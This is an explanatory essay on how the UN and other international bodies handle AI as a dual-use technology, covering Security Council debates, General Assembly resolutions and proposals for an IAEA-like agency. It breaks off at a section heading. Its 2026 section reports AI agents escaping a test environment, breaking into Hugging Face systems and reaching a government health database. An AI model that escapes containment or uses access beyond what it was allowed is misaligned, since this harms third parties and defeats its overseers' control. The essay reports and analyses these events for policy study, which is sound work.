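# The United Nations, other international bodies and the dual-use character of AI

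## What dual-use means for AI, and what an international body can do about it

A technology is dual-use when the same item can serve two very different purposes. The term comes from export control, the law governing what may leave a country, and for decades officials applied it to goods such as machine tools, chemicals and uranium. It fits artificial intelligence (AI) unusually well, because the same system can find a software flaw for an engineer to repair or an attacker to exploit. Since 2023, the Security Council and General Assembly of the United Nations (UN), along with several organisations outside the UN, have debated what states should do about this. They have mostly produced advice. Some states have meanwhile passed laws on AI or set up institutes to test it, but it is unclear how much the advice influenced them.

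### Two meanings of the term

In export control law, dual-use means having both civilian and military uses. Most UN texts on AI use the term more broadly to mean able to serve both beneficial and harmful ends, whoever the user is.

A technology can easily be dual-use in one sense without the other. A model that predicts when an engine part will wear out is dual-use in the narrow sense, because an airline can use it to avoid delays and an air force can use it to keep its transport planes flying, but neither is misusing it. A model that clones voices is dual-use in the broad sense, even if no military uses it. A patient who is losing the power of speech can use it to go on speaking in a familiar voice, and a fraudster can use it to phone the patient's mother and ask for money.

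An official can apply the narrow sense of dual-use (civilian or military) by checking who the buyer is, but applying the broad sense (helpful or harmful) means guessing at intentions, often those of millions of users. The distinction also matters at the UN because several of its texts on AI cover only civilian AI, so their drafters could deal with fraud but had to leave out military uses.

### Why a model is harder to control than uranium

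People who want an international agency for AI often take the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as their model. Its inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material from power stations to weapons, which is a dual-use problem in the narrow sense. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors run on fuel enriched to between 3 and 5 per cent, while a weapon designer wants roughly 90 per cent. Enriching uranium from reactor grade to weapons grade takes a plant full of centrifuges, and the product is a physical material that inspectors can weigh, sample and seal. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235, in highly enriched form, as about the amount from which someone could make a bomb.

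An AI model is a file of numbers, called its trained parameters. Copying the file costs almost nothing and leaves the original in place, so an inventory check may not reveal a theft. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, so guarding the file no longer restricts access, and the developer can no longer withdraw or monitor the model.

Enriched uranium has few uses, so an agency can consider each one and decide whether to allow it. An agency cannot do this for a general-purpose AI model, which can perform, or be adapted to perform, a wide variety of tasks. Nuclear expertise developed in state laboratories, whereas private companies build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. A government may learn what such a model can do only when the company tells it.

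Dual use also makes AI development hard to inspect. An inspector in a data centre sees racks of chips that could be training a translation system or a system that writes malware, and the operator can switch between the two by starting a different program.

The comparison makes the nuclear system look somewhat more effective than it has been. Before 1991 Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while IAEA inspectors were visiting the sites it had declared, and the agency adopted its model agreement for more intrusive inspections only in 1997. AI also has one ingredient that resembles uranium. Advanced chips are physical objects, few firms can make them, and customs officers can stop them at a border. People who hope to control AI by controlling a material therefore usually focus on chips.

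### The cryptography findings of late 2026

Encryption protects bank logins, telephone calls and Wi-Fi by relying on mathematical problems that are very hard to solve without the key. Someone who discovers a faster solution can use it to read other people's messages, or can warn those people to change their encryption. Two sets of such discoveries by AI models became public in late November and early December 2026, and many people mistook them for one. The security researcher Soghoian (2026) distinguishes between them in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*.

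On 30 November Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, published in full a set of results on lattices, the mathematics behind many schemes designed to withstand future quantum computers (post-quantum cryptography). According to the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the results could help both attackers and defenders. The most prominent is an attack, designed to run on a quantum computer, against "structured" lattices, which have an algebraic pattern that makes encryption more efficient but also gives attackers something to exploit. Other results strengthen the theoretical case for unstructured lattices, which are less efficient.

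The attack is theoretical for now. Against the current US standards, it would need vastly more computation than older attacks, which are themselves far from feasible, though CIRG thinks it is reasonable to expect improvements soon. Anthropic also handled the results fairly openly, showing them to several CIRG members two weeks before publication. NIST (2026), the US agency that sets civilian cryptographic standards, had assessed the results by 3 December and said it was still confident in its post-quantum standards.

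The other set concerns encryption that people use today, and almost everything about it is secret. On 2 December the NSA (the National Security Agency, which breaks codes and eavesdrops for the US government) and two other US agencies announced that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, issued a joint statement. The firms wrote that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models, that the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed, and that they have no connection with the lattice papers. Neither the agencies nor the firms named the algorithms.

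#### Who knew, and what the NSA wanted

Few people know the details. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google took their progress to the NSA and to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's institute for testing advanced models. The secret held for months. Cloudflare, a large internet infrastructure company, was also briefed, according to its chief executive. As Soghoian understands it, the outside experts who know have had to promise silence. The chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told journalists that the agency heard of the discovery from its US partner through classified channels (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). Judging by the public record, a ministry in a country without a similar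 US partner has no more information than a newspaper reader.

The NSA asked Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI-powered cryptography research, and all three have done so, according to sources in a Reuters report that The Jerusalem Post published as *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*. One source said Anthropic stopped in October. VandeHei was less sure that every firm had complied. The NSA is also considering rules for any work that continues. People in the industry would need government security clearances for sensitive cryptography, the agency would see significant findings first, and the companies would limit what paying customers can do with the models in this field. Reuters could not determine whether these would be formal requirements or which agency would enforce them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that the government should make such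 decisions.

The NSA wanted operators of classified and military networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to quantum-resistant encryption, Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds*. Eight large technology companies, including Apple and Microsoft, publicly backed the government's push to speed up the transition. In *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, an academic cryptographer told Paoletto that such a warning from the NSA was "quite rare".

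#### Whether silence helps

In their joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI wrote that they had restricted access to the findings, would not publish their methods, and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. They did not mention a pause. They cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser for the view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries, and added that "American labs are not the only research labs".

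That last point is hard to reconcile with the pause. The arguments for silence are that China could steal the work, which US intelligence officials feared by VandeHei's account, and that keeping a weakness secret gives defenders a head start. But that head start helps a hospital less if it does not know which of its systems to replace first. And if a laboratory elsewhere finds the same weakness next month, the silence will mostly have kept defenders from learning about it. CIRG instead urged AI companies to share what they tried, which systems resisted attack and how much effort they spent on each.

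The NSA also has conflicting interests as a referee here, because it both protects American codes and breaks foreign ones. An unpublished weakness is a hazard for the first task and an asset for the second. This is dual-use in the narrow sense, with both uses within one agency. As Soghoian noted, only people with access to classified information can say whether the NSA already knew of these particular weaknesses.

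In these accounts, no international body took part in the decisions. The only cross-border contact on record was between security services, from Washington to London. There is a UN norm on the subject, but it is voluntary. In 2015 a UN-mandated group of government experts recommended that states encourage responsible reporting of vulnerabilities in information technology and share the remedies. That year the General Assembly called on member states to be guided by the experts' report. Anthropic and OpenAI did not refer to the norm in their statement.

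### Which instruments can bind a state

International bodies work with a handful of instruments, and only treaties and Security Council decisions can place a state under a legal duty.

A treaty binds only the states that join it. Ratification can take years, and many treaties let members withdraw. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 lets a member leave on three months' notice, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

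A Security Council decision reaches further. Under Article 25 of the UN Charter all 193 member states have agreed to carry out the Council's decisions, including the great majority that have no seat on it. In 2004, with resolution 1540, the Council required every state to have laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons out of the hands of terrorists and other non-state groups, down to controls on related materials. The catch is the voting rule. A decision of this kind needs nine of fifteen votes and no veto from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States. Since the leading AI companies are mostly American and Chinese, a binding decision on AI would need the consent, or at least the abstention, of the two governments with most to lose from it. (The Council can also hold a debate and decide nothing, which binds no one.)

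A General Assembly resolution is a recommendation to states. Each member has one vote and none has a veto. The Assembly does have power over the UN's own institutions, so it can create a panel, convene a conference and pay for both. It often adopts texts by consensus, without a vote, when no state formally objects. This can hide a good deal of reluctance, which a recorded vote reveals because the UN publishes each state's yes, no or abstention.

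Such recommendations are a form of soft law, as are the principles and declarations that states agree on without binding themselves legally. Soft law is quicker to make than treaties. A parliament can later copy the wording into a statute, which then binds people in that country because their own parliament enacted it.

An expert panel assesses evidence and reports to governments, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has done since 1988. It has no power over anyone, but it can give a shared account of the facts to governments that have no testers of their own. Many governments would have benefited from such an account in December 2026.

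A control list sets out the goods, software and technology that a company may export only with a government licence. States often draw up such lists together, as the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement do for dual-use goods. Exporters are legally bound by the common list only once their own state writes it into law. In the 1990s, the US government tried to control the use and export of many advanced encryption programs but ultimately failed, according to a Reuters report on the NSA.

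### Four questions about influence

Since most of these instruments cannot compel anybody, their effect has to be visible in what states do afterwards. Four questions help to find it:

1. What did the forum produce?
2. Whom does it bind?
3. Which national law or institution can be traced to it?
4. Would the state have acted anyway?

Documents establish what a forum produced and whom it binds. Tracing a law back to an international text requires documentary evidence, such as a citation in the statute, a minister's explanation to parliament, or a draft that changed after a summit.

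A national law's resemblance to an international text is poor evidence that the state would not have acted without the text. The same alarming model or scandal may have prompted both the diplomats and the legislators. Officials already preparing a bill at home may also write its phrases into the international text during negotiations, and a later reader who finds them in both places may wrongly credit the text. It helps to know whether a bill existed before the international text did, and how comparable states that never signed up to it acted.

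The US response to the cryptography findings was close to what the UN's 2015 norm recommends, but there is no sign that anyone in Washington had the norm in mind. The norm favours reporting vulnerabilities and sharing remedies. US agencies received reports from companies, kept them secret for months, and in December 2026 told the public that a problem existed and pointed to a remedy. President Trump had already signed an executive order that June to speed up the move to post-quantum encryption, and the agencies explained their actions by citing American leadership and the security of American infrastructure. Washington would very likely have acted without the norm.

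Even the influence of the findings is hard to measure this way. Britain's cyber agency learned of the discovery from its American partner and judged it valid, but did not change its timetable. The deadline for the highest-priority systems is still the end of 2030.

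## The Security Council debates and the calls for binding limits on AI

The Security Council is the only UN body that could order all member states to act on AI. Its members have discussed AI in at least five formal meetings since July 2023 but have not adopted a resolution on it.

### The debates of 2023 to 2025

A different member presides over the Security Council each month and can choose a theme for debate. The United Kingdom chose AI for 18 July 2023, while it was preparing the first international summit on AI safety. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told members that AI could help peacekeepers monitor ceasefires and spot patterns of violence (*Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). He also warned that terrorists, criminals or states could use it to kill on a horrific scale. Guterres was describing dual use in the broad sense, and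 he included both military and civilian applications.

He expected governing AI to be hard because powerful models were already in public hands, private companies led the field, and AI tools, unlike nuclear material, could move around the world almost without trace. Even so, he welcomed calls for a new UN body and named three existing bodies as possible models: the IAEA, the International Civil Aviation Organization and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The three do very different work. The IAEA inspects nuclear facilities, the aviation body writes technical standards, and the climate panel summarises research.

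The permanent members disagreed more about who should deal with AI than about the technology itself. Britain's foreign secretary argued that AI crosses borders and therefore needs global governance. China's ambassador wanted the UN to coordinate that governance, and accused an unnamed developed country of obstructing other countries' technological progress. The American delegate said no state should use AI to censor or repress people, and France hoped AI would be used for peace. Russia doubted that anyone knew enough about the risks to treat AI as a threat to global stability. Most of the speeches were general, as the UN's summary, *International Community Must Urgently Confront New Reality of Generative, Artificial Intelligence*, shows.

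The United States called the next meeting, on 19 December 2024, and its secretary of state, Antony Blinken, chaired it. Security Council Report's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a preview by an independent organisation that follows the Council, listed two prominent researchers, Yann LeCun of Meta and Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, as speakers. Guterres said AI was already identifying food shortages and predicting where people would have to flee. He also warned that it was outpacing the human ability to govern it and threatening human control over weapons. Russia had changed its complaint and, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Use of Artificial Intelligence in Conflicts*, now warned against imposing rules and norms led by the West.

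At that meeting, the United States still counted as a champion of AI diplomacy. In the statement *AI presents significant opportunities to support international peace and security*, British deputy ambassador Kariuki thanked the United States for its "international leadership" on AI governance and for the first General Assembly resolution on the subject.

Nine months later, on 24 September 2025, South Korea called an open debate, in which states outside the Council may also speak. Guterres again described both benefits, such as early warning of violence, and the danger that states and armed groups would turn AI into a weapon. The United Nations' *Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It* reports that speakers called AI a "double-edged sword". Britain's deputy prime minister listed better logistics and earlier warnings among the gains, and miscalculation in armed conflict among the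 risks.

### The American refusal

In September 2025, US delegate Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, said the United States would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" of AI. The Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* interprets this as a refusal of any international oversight.

According to the automatic transcript *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), Kratsios reasoned that AI would bring prosperity through the freedom of citizens and the independence of nations, and that bureaucratic management would get in the way. He also described worry about "so-called existential risk" as an obstacle to progress. This did not rule out cooperation between governments. The day before, Trump had told the General Assembly that he wanted an AI system to help verify the ban on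 biological weapons, and that he hoped the UN could play a constructive role.

Other governments responded the same week. China's vice foreign minister supported a central role for the UN and opposed unilateralism. Spain's prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, called the UN the legitimate and inclusive place to build a shared approach. The NBC News report *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly* described a clash between the United States and world leaders. On 31 December four Council members, Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece, issued a joint statement on AI and security. The other eleven members, including four of the five permanent ones, did not join it. The Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era* credits the statement to Slovenia's initiative.

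The American view has merit because the government with jurisdiction over a laboratory can act faster than 193 governments can agree, and unlike the UN, it can demand documents and bring prosecutions. But national oversight mainly helps the people who live under that government. If an American company's system does damage in another country, that country cannot inspect the laboratory or order it to stop a test, though in 2025 this concern was mostly hypothetical.

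### Loss of control reaches the Council

The risk of losing control of AI stopped being hypothetical in the summer of 2026. In July, AI agents (programs that pursue a task over many steps with little supervision) escaped a closed test environment at OpenAI and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*). Anthropic reported four cases in which its own models had reached outside systems during similar tests. On 23 September, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics.

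The Council met the same day. France, which had called the meeting, invited the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face, together with Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI. Bengio said the agents "took actions that would be crimes if committed by a human". He wanted governments to license frontier AI, and rejected the companies' excuse that competition leaves them no choice. Dario Amodei of Anthropic told members that badly managed AI could endanger all of humanity. OpenAI's Sam Altman said that laboratories in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions alone, as Reuters reported in *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026).

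The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes the meeting as the Security Council's first specifically about the safety of increasingly capable AI. France argued that the subject belonged before the Council because AI gives more people access to dual-use expertise in cyber operations, biology and chemistry, and so affects international security. This resembles the argument behind resolution 1540, the 2004 decision on keeping weapons of mass destruction from terrorists. But it covers only part of what the speakers came to discuss. Dual-use, even in the broad sense, concerns what people do with a tool. Nobody at OpenAI had asked the agents to attack Hugging Face, so a rule that separates good users from bad ones would not have prevented the attack.

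Xinhua's Chinese-language report by 尚 and 谭 (2026), *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, covers the statements of all five permanent members. France's foreign minister urged states to write common rules within the UN. His British counterpart wanted governments to make AI companies transparent and to prepare for accidents, arguing that countries would get the full benefits only with regulation. China called for solidarity and equal attention to development and security. Russia wanted humans to keep control of AI but thought that each state should decide how, and that any international dialogue should be strictly between governments and by consensus. Kratsios, speaking for the United States again, said that rapid progress was no reason to pause and that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

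Trump had been blunter in the General Assembly a day earlier. Roytburg (2026) reported in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* that he used that phrase for international oversight of AI and compared people who fear AI to those who warned about global warming. Gold (2026) wrote in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* that the speech left the White House at odds even with the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping. China does not oppose international oversight within a UN framework, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). That position is easy to hold while Washington refuses oversight, because Beijing has not yet had to say whether foreign inspectors could enter a Chinese data centre.

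The two governments reached what the Center on International Cooperation describes as a narrow deal on AI incidents. So the United States seems to object mainly to global bodies, and much less to discussing accidents with its chief rival.

In November, under Latvia's presidency, the Council held an open debate on conflict resolution and new technology. Guterres spoke about AI-enabled targeting and the spread of falsehoods, and said the line between civilian and military uses was blurring. His requests had become more specific since 2023. According to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), he wanted common baselines for frontier systems, shared methods for verifying risks, independent oversight, and accountability for the companies. He was still asking states to begin negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons. In 2023 he had hoped they would finish it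 by 2026.

### Why the Council has decided nothing

Council members have agreed on some limited wording. In October 2024, under Switzerland's presidency, the Council adopted a presidential statement on scientific developments and international security. Such statements require the consent of all fifteen members and do not normally bind states. In September 2026, members prepared a presidential statement on terrorism after reportedly tense talks that touched on new language about technology, according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026).

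To impose sanctions or other compulsory measures under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, the Council must first determine under Article 39 that a threat to the peace exists. In *Aware but Unwired* (2026), the Center on International Cooperation finds that members have done little to work out how AI fits this test. It may be unclear which state, if any, is responsible for an attack by an AI agent, and the Council has no regular access to technical experts who could help it find out. A dedicated committee on AI might fill that gap, but the permanent members do not agree enough to create one.

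The same paper nonetheless defends the debates, arguing that states that keep repeating a phrase such as "meaningful human control" may gradually build customary international law, the unwritten rules that bind states because states follow them in practice and believe they must. This is possible, though giving speeches is easier than following a rule in practice. Customary law also exempts a state that objects persistently while a rule is forming, and the United States has objected to global governance of AI in September of two successive years. A customary rule that humans must decide on the use of nuclear weapons would be easier to build, because several nuclear powers have already endorsed the principle.

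### An atomic agency for AI

Two days before France's meeting, leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission asked UN members to explore creating an international AI institution that would set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. The leaders of Germany, Canada, Kenya and Singapore were among those who signed the statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, which Finland's president published in September 2026. None of the Security Council's permanent members, including France, was on the published list of signatories.

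The idea of an international agency for AI predates the incidents. In May 2023 OpenAI's leaders wrote that the world would probably need something like the IAEA for superintelligence, with power to inspect systems and restrict their deployment. Guterres's advisory body on AI considered an agency in 2024 and did not recommend one at that stage, but did not rule one out if the risks became more serious.

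A state without nuclear weapons that joins the Non-Proliferation Treaty must declare its nuclear material to the IAEA and let the agency check the declaration. Inspectors compare the operator's records with what they count and weigh, and they install cameras and seals. Since the 1990s they have also wiped surfaces with cloths to pick up particles from undeclared enrichment. If a state breaks its obligations, the agency's board can report it to the Security Council, as it did with Iran in 2006. An AI agency modelled on the IAEA would therefore send its worst cases to the Security Council, where the United States and China have vetoes.

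Inspectors enforcing binding limits on AI would need to make several kinds of checks. They could count advanced chips and check where they are, ask how much computation went into a training run, test the finished model for dangerous abilities, and examine whether the developer can contain it. The training run is especially hard to check because the same chips can also do harmless work. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed having chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. The developer would give inspectors a record of the run, and the inspectors would repeat small parts of it to see whether the snapshots match. The method works only if inspectors know where the chips are and the owners cannot tamper with them.

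Inspectors would also need an equivalent of the IAEA's 25 kilograms, an amount that makes a case serious. The European Union's AI Act uses computation, presuming that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. But unlike uranium, a given amount of computation becomes more potent over time, as developers find ways to do more with less. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given level of language-model performance had been halving roughly every eight months. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁵ operations to train today would take about an eighth as many in two years, well below the threshold.

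The political problem may be worse than the technical ones. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets the five states with Security Council vetoes keep nuclear weapons, and they accept inspections only at sites they choose to offer. They could support a strict system because it mostly restrained other countries. An AI agency that gave them the same exemption would miss nearly everything worth inspecting, since the leading developers are mostly American and Chinese. Its inspectors would also need access to what those companies guard most closely. A thief needs only one copy of a model, and an inspector who can examine it thoroughly may be able to help someone steal it.

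Supporters can answer that mutual suspicion is the reason to have inspectors. Eleven days before the Council met, Amodei had asked AI companies to improve their models more slowly. A company or country that slows down wants to know that its rivals have done so too, and is unlikely to take their word for it. The United States and the Soviet Union distrusted each other and still backed the IAEA. A new body could also start with easier tasks than inspecting data centres, such as collecting incident reports and testing models for countries that have no testers. The deal between Washington and Beijing suggests that reporting, at least, is politically possible. Such a body would do far less than the IAEA, but it would have given Australia somewhere to take its complaint.

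### The Red Lines deadline

Some campaigners want to start with prohibitions rather than an institution. On 22 September 2025 the journalist and Nobel peace laureate Maria Ressa announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the General Assembly. The signatories were over 70 organisations and more than 200 prominent people, including ten Nobel laureates, several former heads of state or government, Bengio, and a few senior employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They asked governments to agree on red lines for AI, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026.

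The signatories left governments to decide what to prohibit, but the organisers gave examples. Some would ban uses of AI, such as commanding nuclear weapons, killing without human control, mass surveillance, or impersonating a human being. Others would ban AI systems, whoever runs them, that copy themselves without permission, that people cannot shut down, that help build weapons of mass destruction, or that could disrupt critical infrastructure through uncontrolled cyberattacks.

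A ban on self-copying is attractive because enforcing it doesn't require guessing a user's intentions. A ban on helping to build biological weapons is harder to enforce, because much of the same knowledge helps people make vaccines. Someone would have to decide how much help is too much, and test for it.

In early December 2026, less than four weeks before the deadline, governments had not concluded the agreement. The leaders who signed the September call referred to capability thresholds without naming any. In November the French presidency published the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), a declaration that commits policymakers, researchers and developers to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. Britain has proposed a Manchester Compact for 2027. A few of the red lines already exist in laws or diplomatic statements that predate the campaign.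 The European Union's ban on social scoring took effect in February 2025, and the American and Chinese presidents affirmed human control over nuclear decisions in November 2024.

### The four questions

1. **What did the forum produce?** The Council produced debates and some non-binding language on technology. The Red Lines campaign, which is private, produced a petition.
2. **Whom does it bind?** Nobody. Even the leaders' call for a new institution asks states only to explore the idea.
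3. **Which national law or institution can be traced to it?** There is no documented case. The closest thing to a paper trail is the Paris Call, whose drafters cited the Council's September 2026 meeting as part of their groundwork, but that is another declaration.
4. **Would the state have acted anyway?** Britain would have. It announced its AI safety summit in June 2023, a month before it brought AI to the Council. In 2026 the agents' break-ins gave governments a reason to act whether or not the Council met, and the leaders' call came out two days before the meeting.

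## The General Assembly resolutions of 2024 and the Global Digital Compact

The Security Council has never adopted a resolution on AI, but the General Assembly adopted two in 2024. The United States led the first, 78/265 of 21 March, and China led the second, 78/311 of 1 July. In September the Assembly added the Global Digital Compact, a wider agreement on digital technology with a chapter on AI. It adopted all three texts without a vote, and all three are soft law.

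### The American resolution

The US representative presented the first text and told the Assembly that AI was already diagnosing diseases earlier and helping scientists predict floods. She also warned that AI-generated content could damage political debate in a year when more than half the world's population would elect leaders. Her delegation had worked with over 120 countries on the wording, according to the UN's *General Assembly Adopts Landmark Resolution on Steering Artificial Intelligence towards Global Good*. China was not among the sponsors listed on the draft of 11 March but joined later. An Associated Press report in Asharq Al-Awsat, *UN Adopts Resolution on Closing Gap in Access to Artificial Intelligence*, gives a total of 123 co-sponsors.

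In *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), the UN General Assembly expected AI to speed up progress on all 17 Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's targets for 2030. The resolution also lists the risks of designing or using AI in an "improper or malicious" way, including discrimination, damage to public information, loss of privacy, accidents and "compound threats from malicious actors". It does not name cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, or loss of human control. For these risks, it offers only general advice on testing and safeguards.

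UN drafters treat "calls upon" and "urges" as stronger than "encourages" or "invites". The Assembly called upon states to help developing countries gain access to AI, but on safety it mostly used "encourages". It encouraged private companies to obey the law, and it encouraged states, "where appropriate", to do 17 things, one of which is "encouraging effective measures" to find and reduce risks before anyone deploys a system. A state could meet that request by encouraging a laboratory to test its model, even if the laboratory then didn't.

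Several of the 17 items suit a dual-use technology well. They include giving outsiders a way to report flaws and misuse after a system's release, investing in the security of AI systems, and developing watermarks or labels for AI-generated content.

In a blunter paragraph, the Assembly called on states to "refrain from or cease" using AI systems that cannot operate in line with human rights law or that pose undue risks to human rights. This is close to a prohibition, but the Assembly did not list any such systems, so each government judges whether its own systems qualify.

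The drafters put the limit to civilian AI in the resolution's definition of "safe, secure and trustworthy" systems, which must be non-military as well as reliable, explainable, ethical and respectful of human rights. Read literally, the limit applies only where that phrase occurs. The paragraph on ceasing to use certain systems concerns AI in general, so its wording could cover an army's surveillance software. Governments do not seem to have read it that way, and Oneindia's *UN Adopts Resolution with China and US Support* describes both 2024 resolutions as civilian.

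The definition is also hard to satisfy. A few months later, the UN's advisers on AI wrote that nobody understands AI's inner workings well enough to fully control its outputs. On a strict reading of "explainable", no frontier model of 2024 was the kind of AI the Assembly had resolved to promote.

### The Chinese resolution

*Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (UN General Assembly, 2024), China's text, is mostly about capacity-building, meaning help for states that lack the computing power, skills or institutions to use, test or govern AI. It reuses the American wording on improper or malicious use but omits the list of harms that followed it. In the Chinese version, such use "could pose potential risks and challenges".

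The China-led resolution of July 2024 was more explicit about open models than the US-led resolution of March, which mentions open-source AI once, in a clause about research. In the July resolution, the Assembly noted that open models have benefits and risks, and encouraged states to consider both before using open-source AI more widely.

The July resolution's wording on trade reflects China's commercial interests. In March the Assembly had recognised a need for more collaboration towards a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment", and in July it called upon the international community to provide one. The United States had restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022 and was now preparing curbs on investment in Chinese AI, which China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, asked it to drop. China Daily's *Resolution aims to bolster global efforts, advocates equitable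 access to benefits* (2024) includes the phrase about the business environment in its first sentence.

This resolution excludes military AI more neatly than the March text does. A single clause confines the whole resolution to the non-military domain and states that it "does not touch" military development or use. Skills are harder to confine, because an engineer who learns to adapt a language model for a health ministry can do the same for the army, and the resolution has no provision for that.

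Unlike the American text, the July text also included a follow-up. The Assembly asked the Secretary-General to report at its eightieth session on the difficulties developing countries face in building AI capacity, and to do so "within existing resources", which in UN budgeting means without new money.

### The High-level Advisory Body

Neither resolution created an institution. Proposals for institutions came mainly from the High-level Advisory Body on AI, which Guterres convened in October 2023. It had 39 members from 33 countries. According to the UN, he chose them from more than 2,000 nominations. They served in a personal capacity, so their views did not bind any government or employer. Carme Artigas, a former Spanish digital minister, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, co-chaired it. Other members included Mira Murati of OpenAI, Natasha Crampton of Microsoft, the Chinese academics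 Zeng Yi and Zhang Linghan, and Jaan Tallinn, an investor who funds research on AI safety.

The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI published its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, on 19 September 2024. The body had examined seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN and found that 118 countries belonged to none of them. Every country in the UN's Western group belonged to at least one, while 48 of the 54 African countries belonged to none. The choice of initiatives exaggerates the gap somewhat, because one of the seven was a statement by ministers of the Group of Seven, a club of rich democracies that other countries cannot simply join.

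The members chose not to recommend an international agency because, they wrote, nobody had yet made the case for one with powers to verify and enforce, and governments had little interest in an expensive new organisation. They also thought the comparison with nuclear energy was limited, because nuclear weapons are expensive to build and difficult to hide, while AI weapons may not be either.

The members did describe circumstances that could justify a stronger institution, including the prospect of AI systems that people could not control or contain, and the deployment of systems that nobody could trace to a person, company or state. The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 came close to meeting the first condition but did not meet the second, because investigators could identify whose agents were responsible. The members had also warned that a response might come too late if governments waited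 for a threat to emerge. They proposed that a scientific panel keep watch in the meantime, but this helps only if governments are ready to act on its findings.

### What the Compact commits states to

On 22 September 2024, three days after the report, the Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact as an annex to the Pact for the Future, a broad agreement on reforming international cooperation. Russia had proposed an amendment against interference in states' domestic affairs. The Assembly voted 143 to 7, with 15 abstentions, not to consider it, and then adopted the package without a vote, which counts as consensus in the official record.

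In the Compact's chapter on AI, states committed to promoting scientific understanding, transparency and human oversight, making their approaches to governance more compatible, and helping developing countries build capacity. They called on technology companies to build safeguards into model training and to label AI-generated material. The Pact deals with military AI separately, in its chapter on peace and security.

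The two more definite commitments were to establish an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and to start a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. States could promise these more easily than most things in the Compact because no parliament had to change a law. The advisory body had recommended both, along with five other measures that were less successful.

| The advisory body's proposal | What states agreed in the Compact | Result |
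|---|---|---|
| A scientific panel, with yearly reports and extra ones on new risks | A panel, on terms to be settled later | Accepted |
| A policy dialogue twice a year | A dialogue alongside existing UN meetings, with no set frequency | Accepted, with less detail |
| An exchange for AI standards | A call on standards organisations to work together | Weakened |
| A network of capacity-building centres | Partnerships and training programmes | Weakened |
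| A global fund for AI | A request for a report on voluntary financing | Weakened |
| A global framework for AI training data | A working group on data governance in general | Mostly dropped |
| An AI office in the UN Secretariat | Plans for an office covering all digital technology | Broadened |

Of the advisory body's proposals, states scaled back the fund the most. The body wanted it to pay for shared computing, data sets and testing tools in countries that could not afford them. States asked the Secretary-General only for "innovative voluntary financing options" that took the idea into account. Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building* describes the report he delivered in July 2025 on how to give every country a "minimum irreducible AI capacity". The UN's progress page for this commitment, *Objective 5.9*, now lists the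 task as completed. The task was only to submit a report, so its completion does not mean that anyone has paid for computing resources.

The advisory body's final report can hardly have inspired the parts of the Compact that resemble it, because governments had already been negotiating for months and drafts from spring 2024 included a panel and a dialogue. The OECD's *UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence (HLAB-AI)* (2025) describes the body's recommendations as having "provided inspiration" for states. This is more plausible for the interim report of December 2023, which came early enough to influence the negotiations. The two efforts also shared staff, since Amandeep Singh Gill, the Secretary-General's envoy on technology, sat on the advisory body and his office supported the negotiations.

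Spain and Costa Rica then led talks on how the panel and the dialogue would work. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly established both through resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025).

### Did vagueness buy the consensus?

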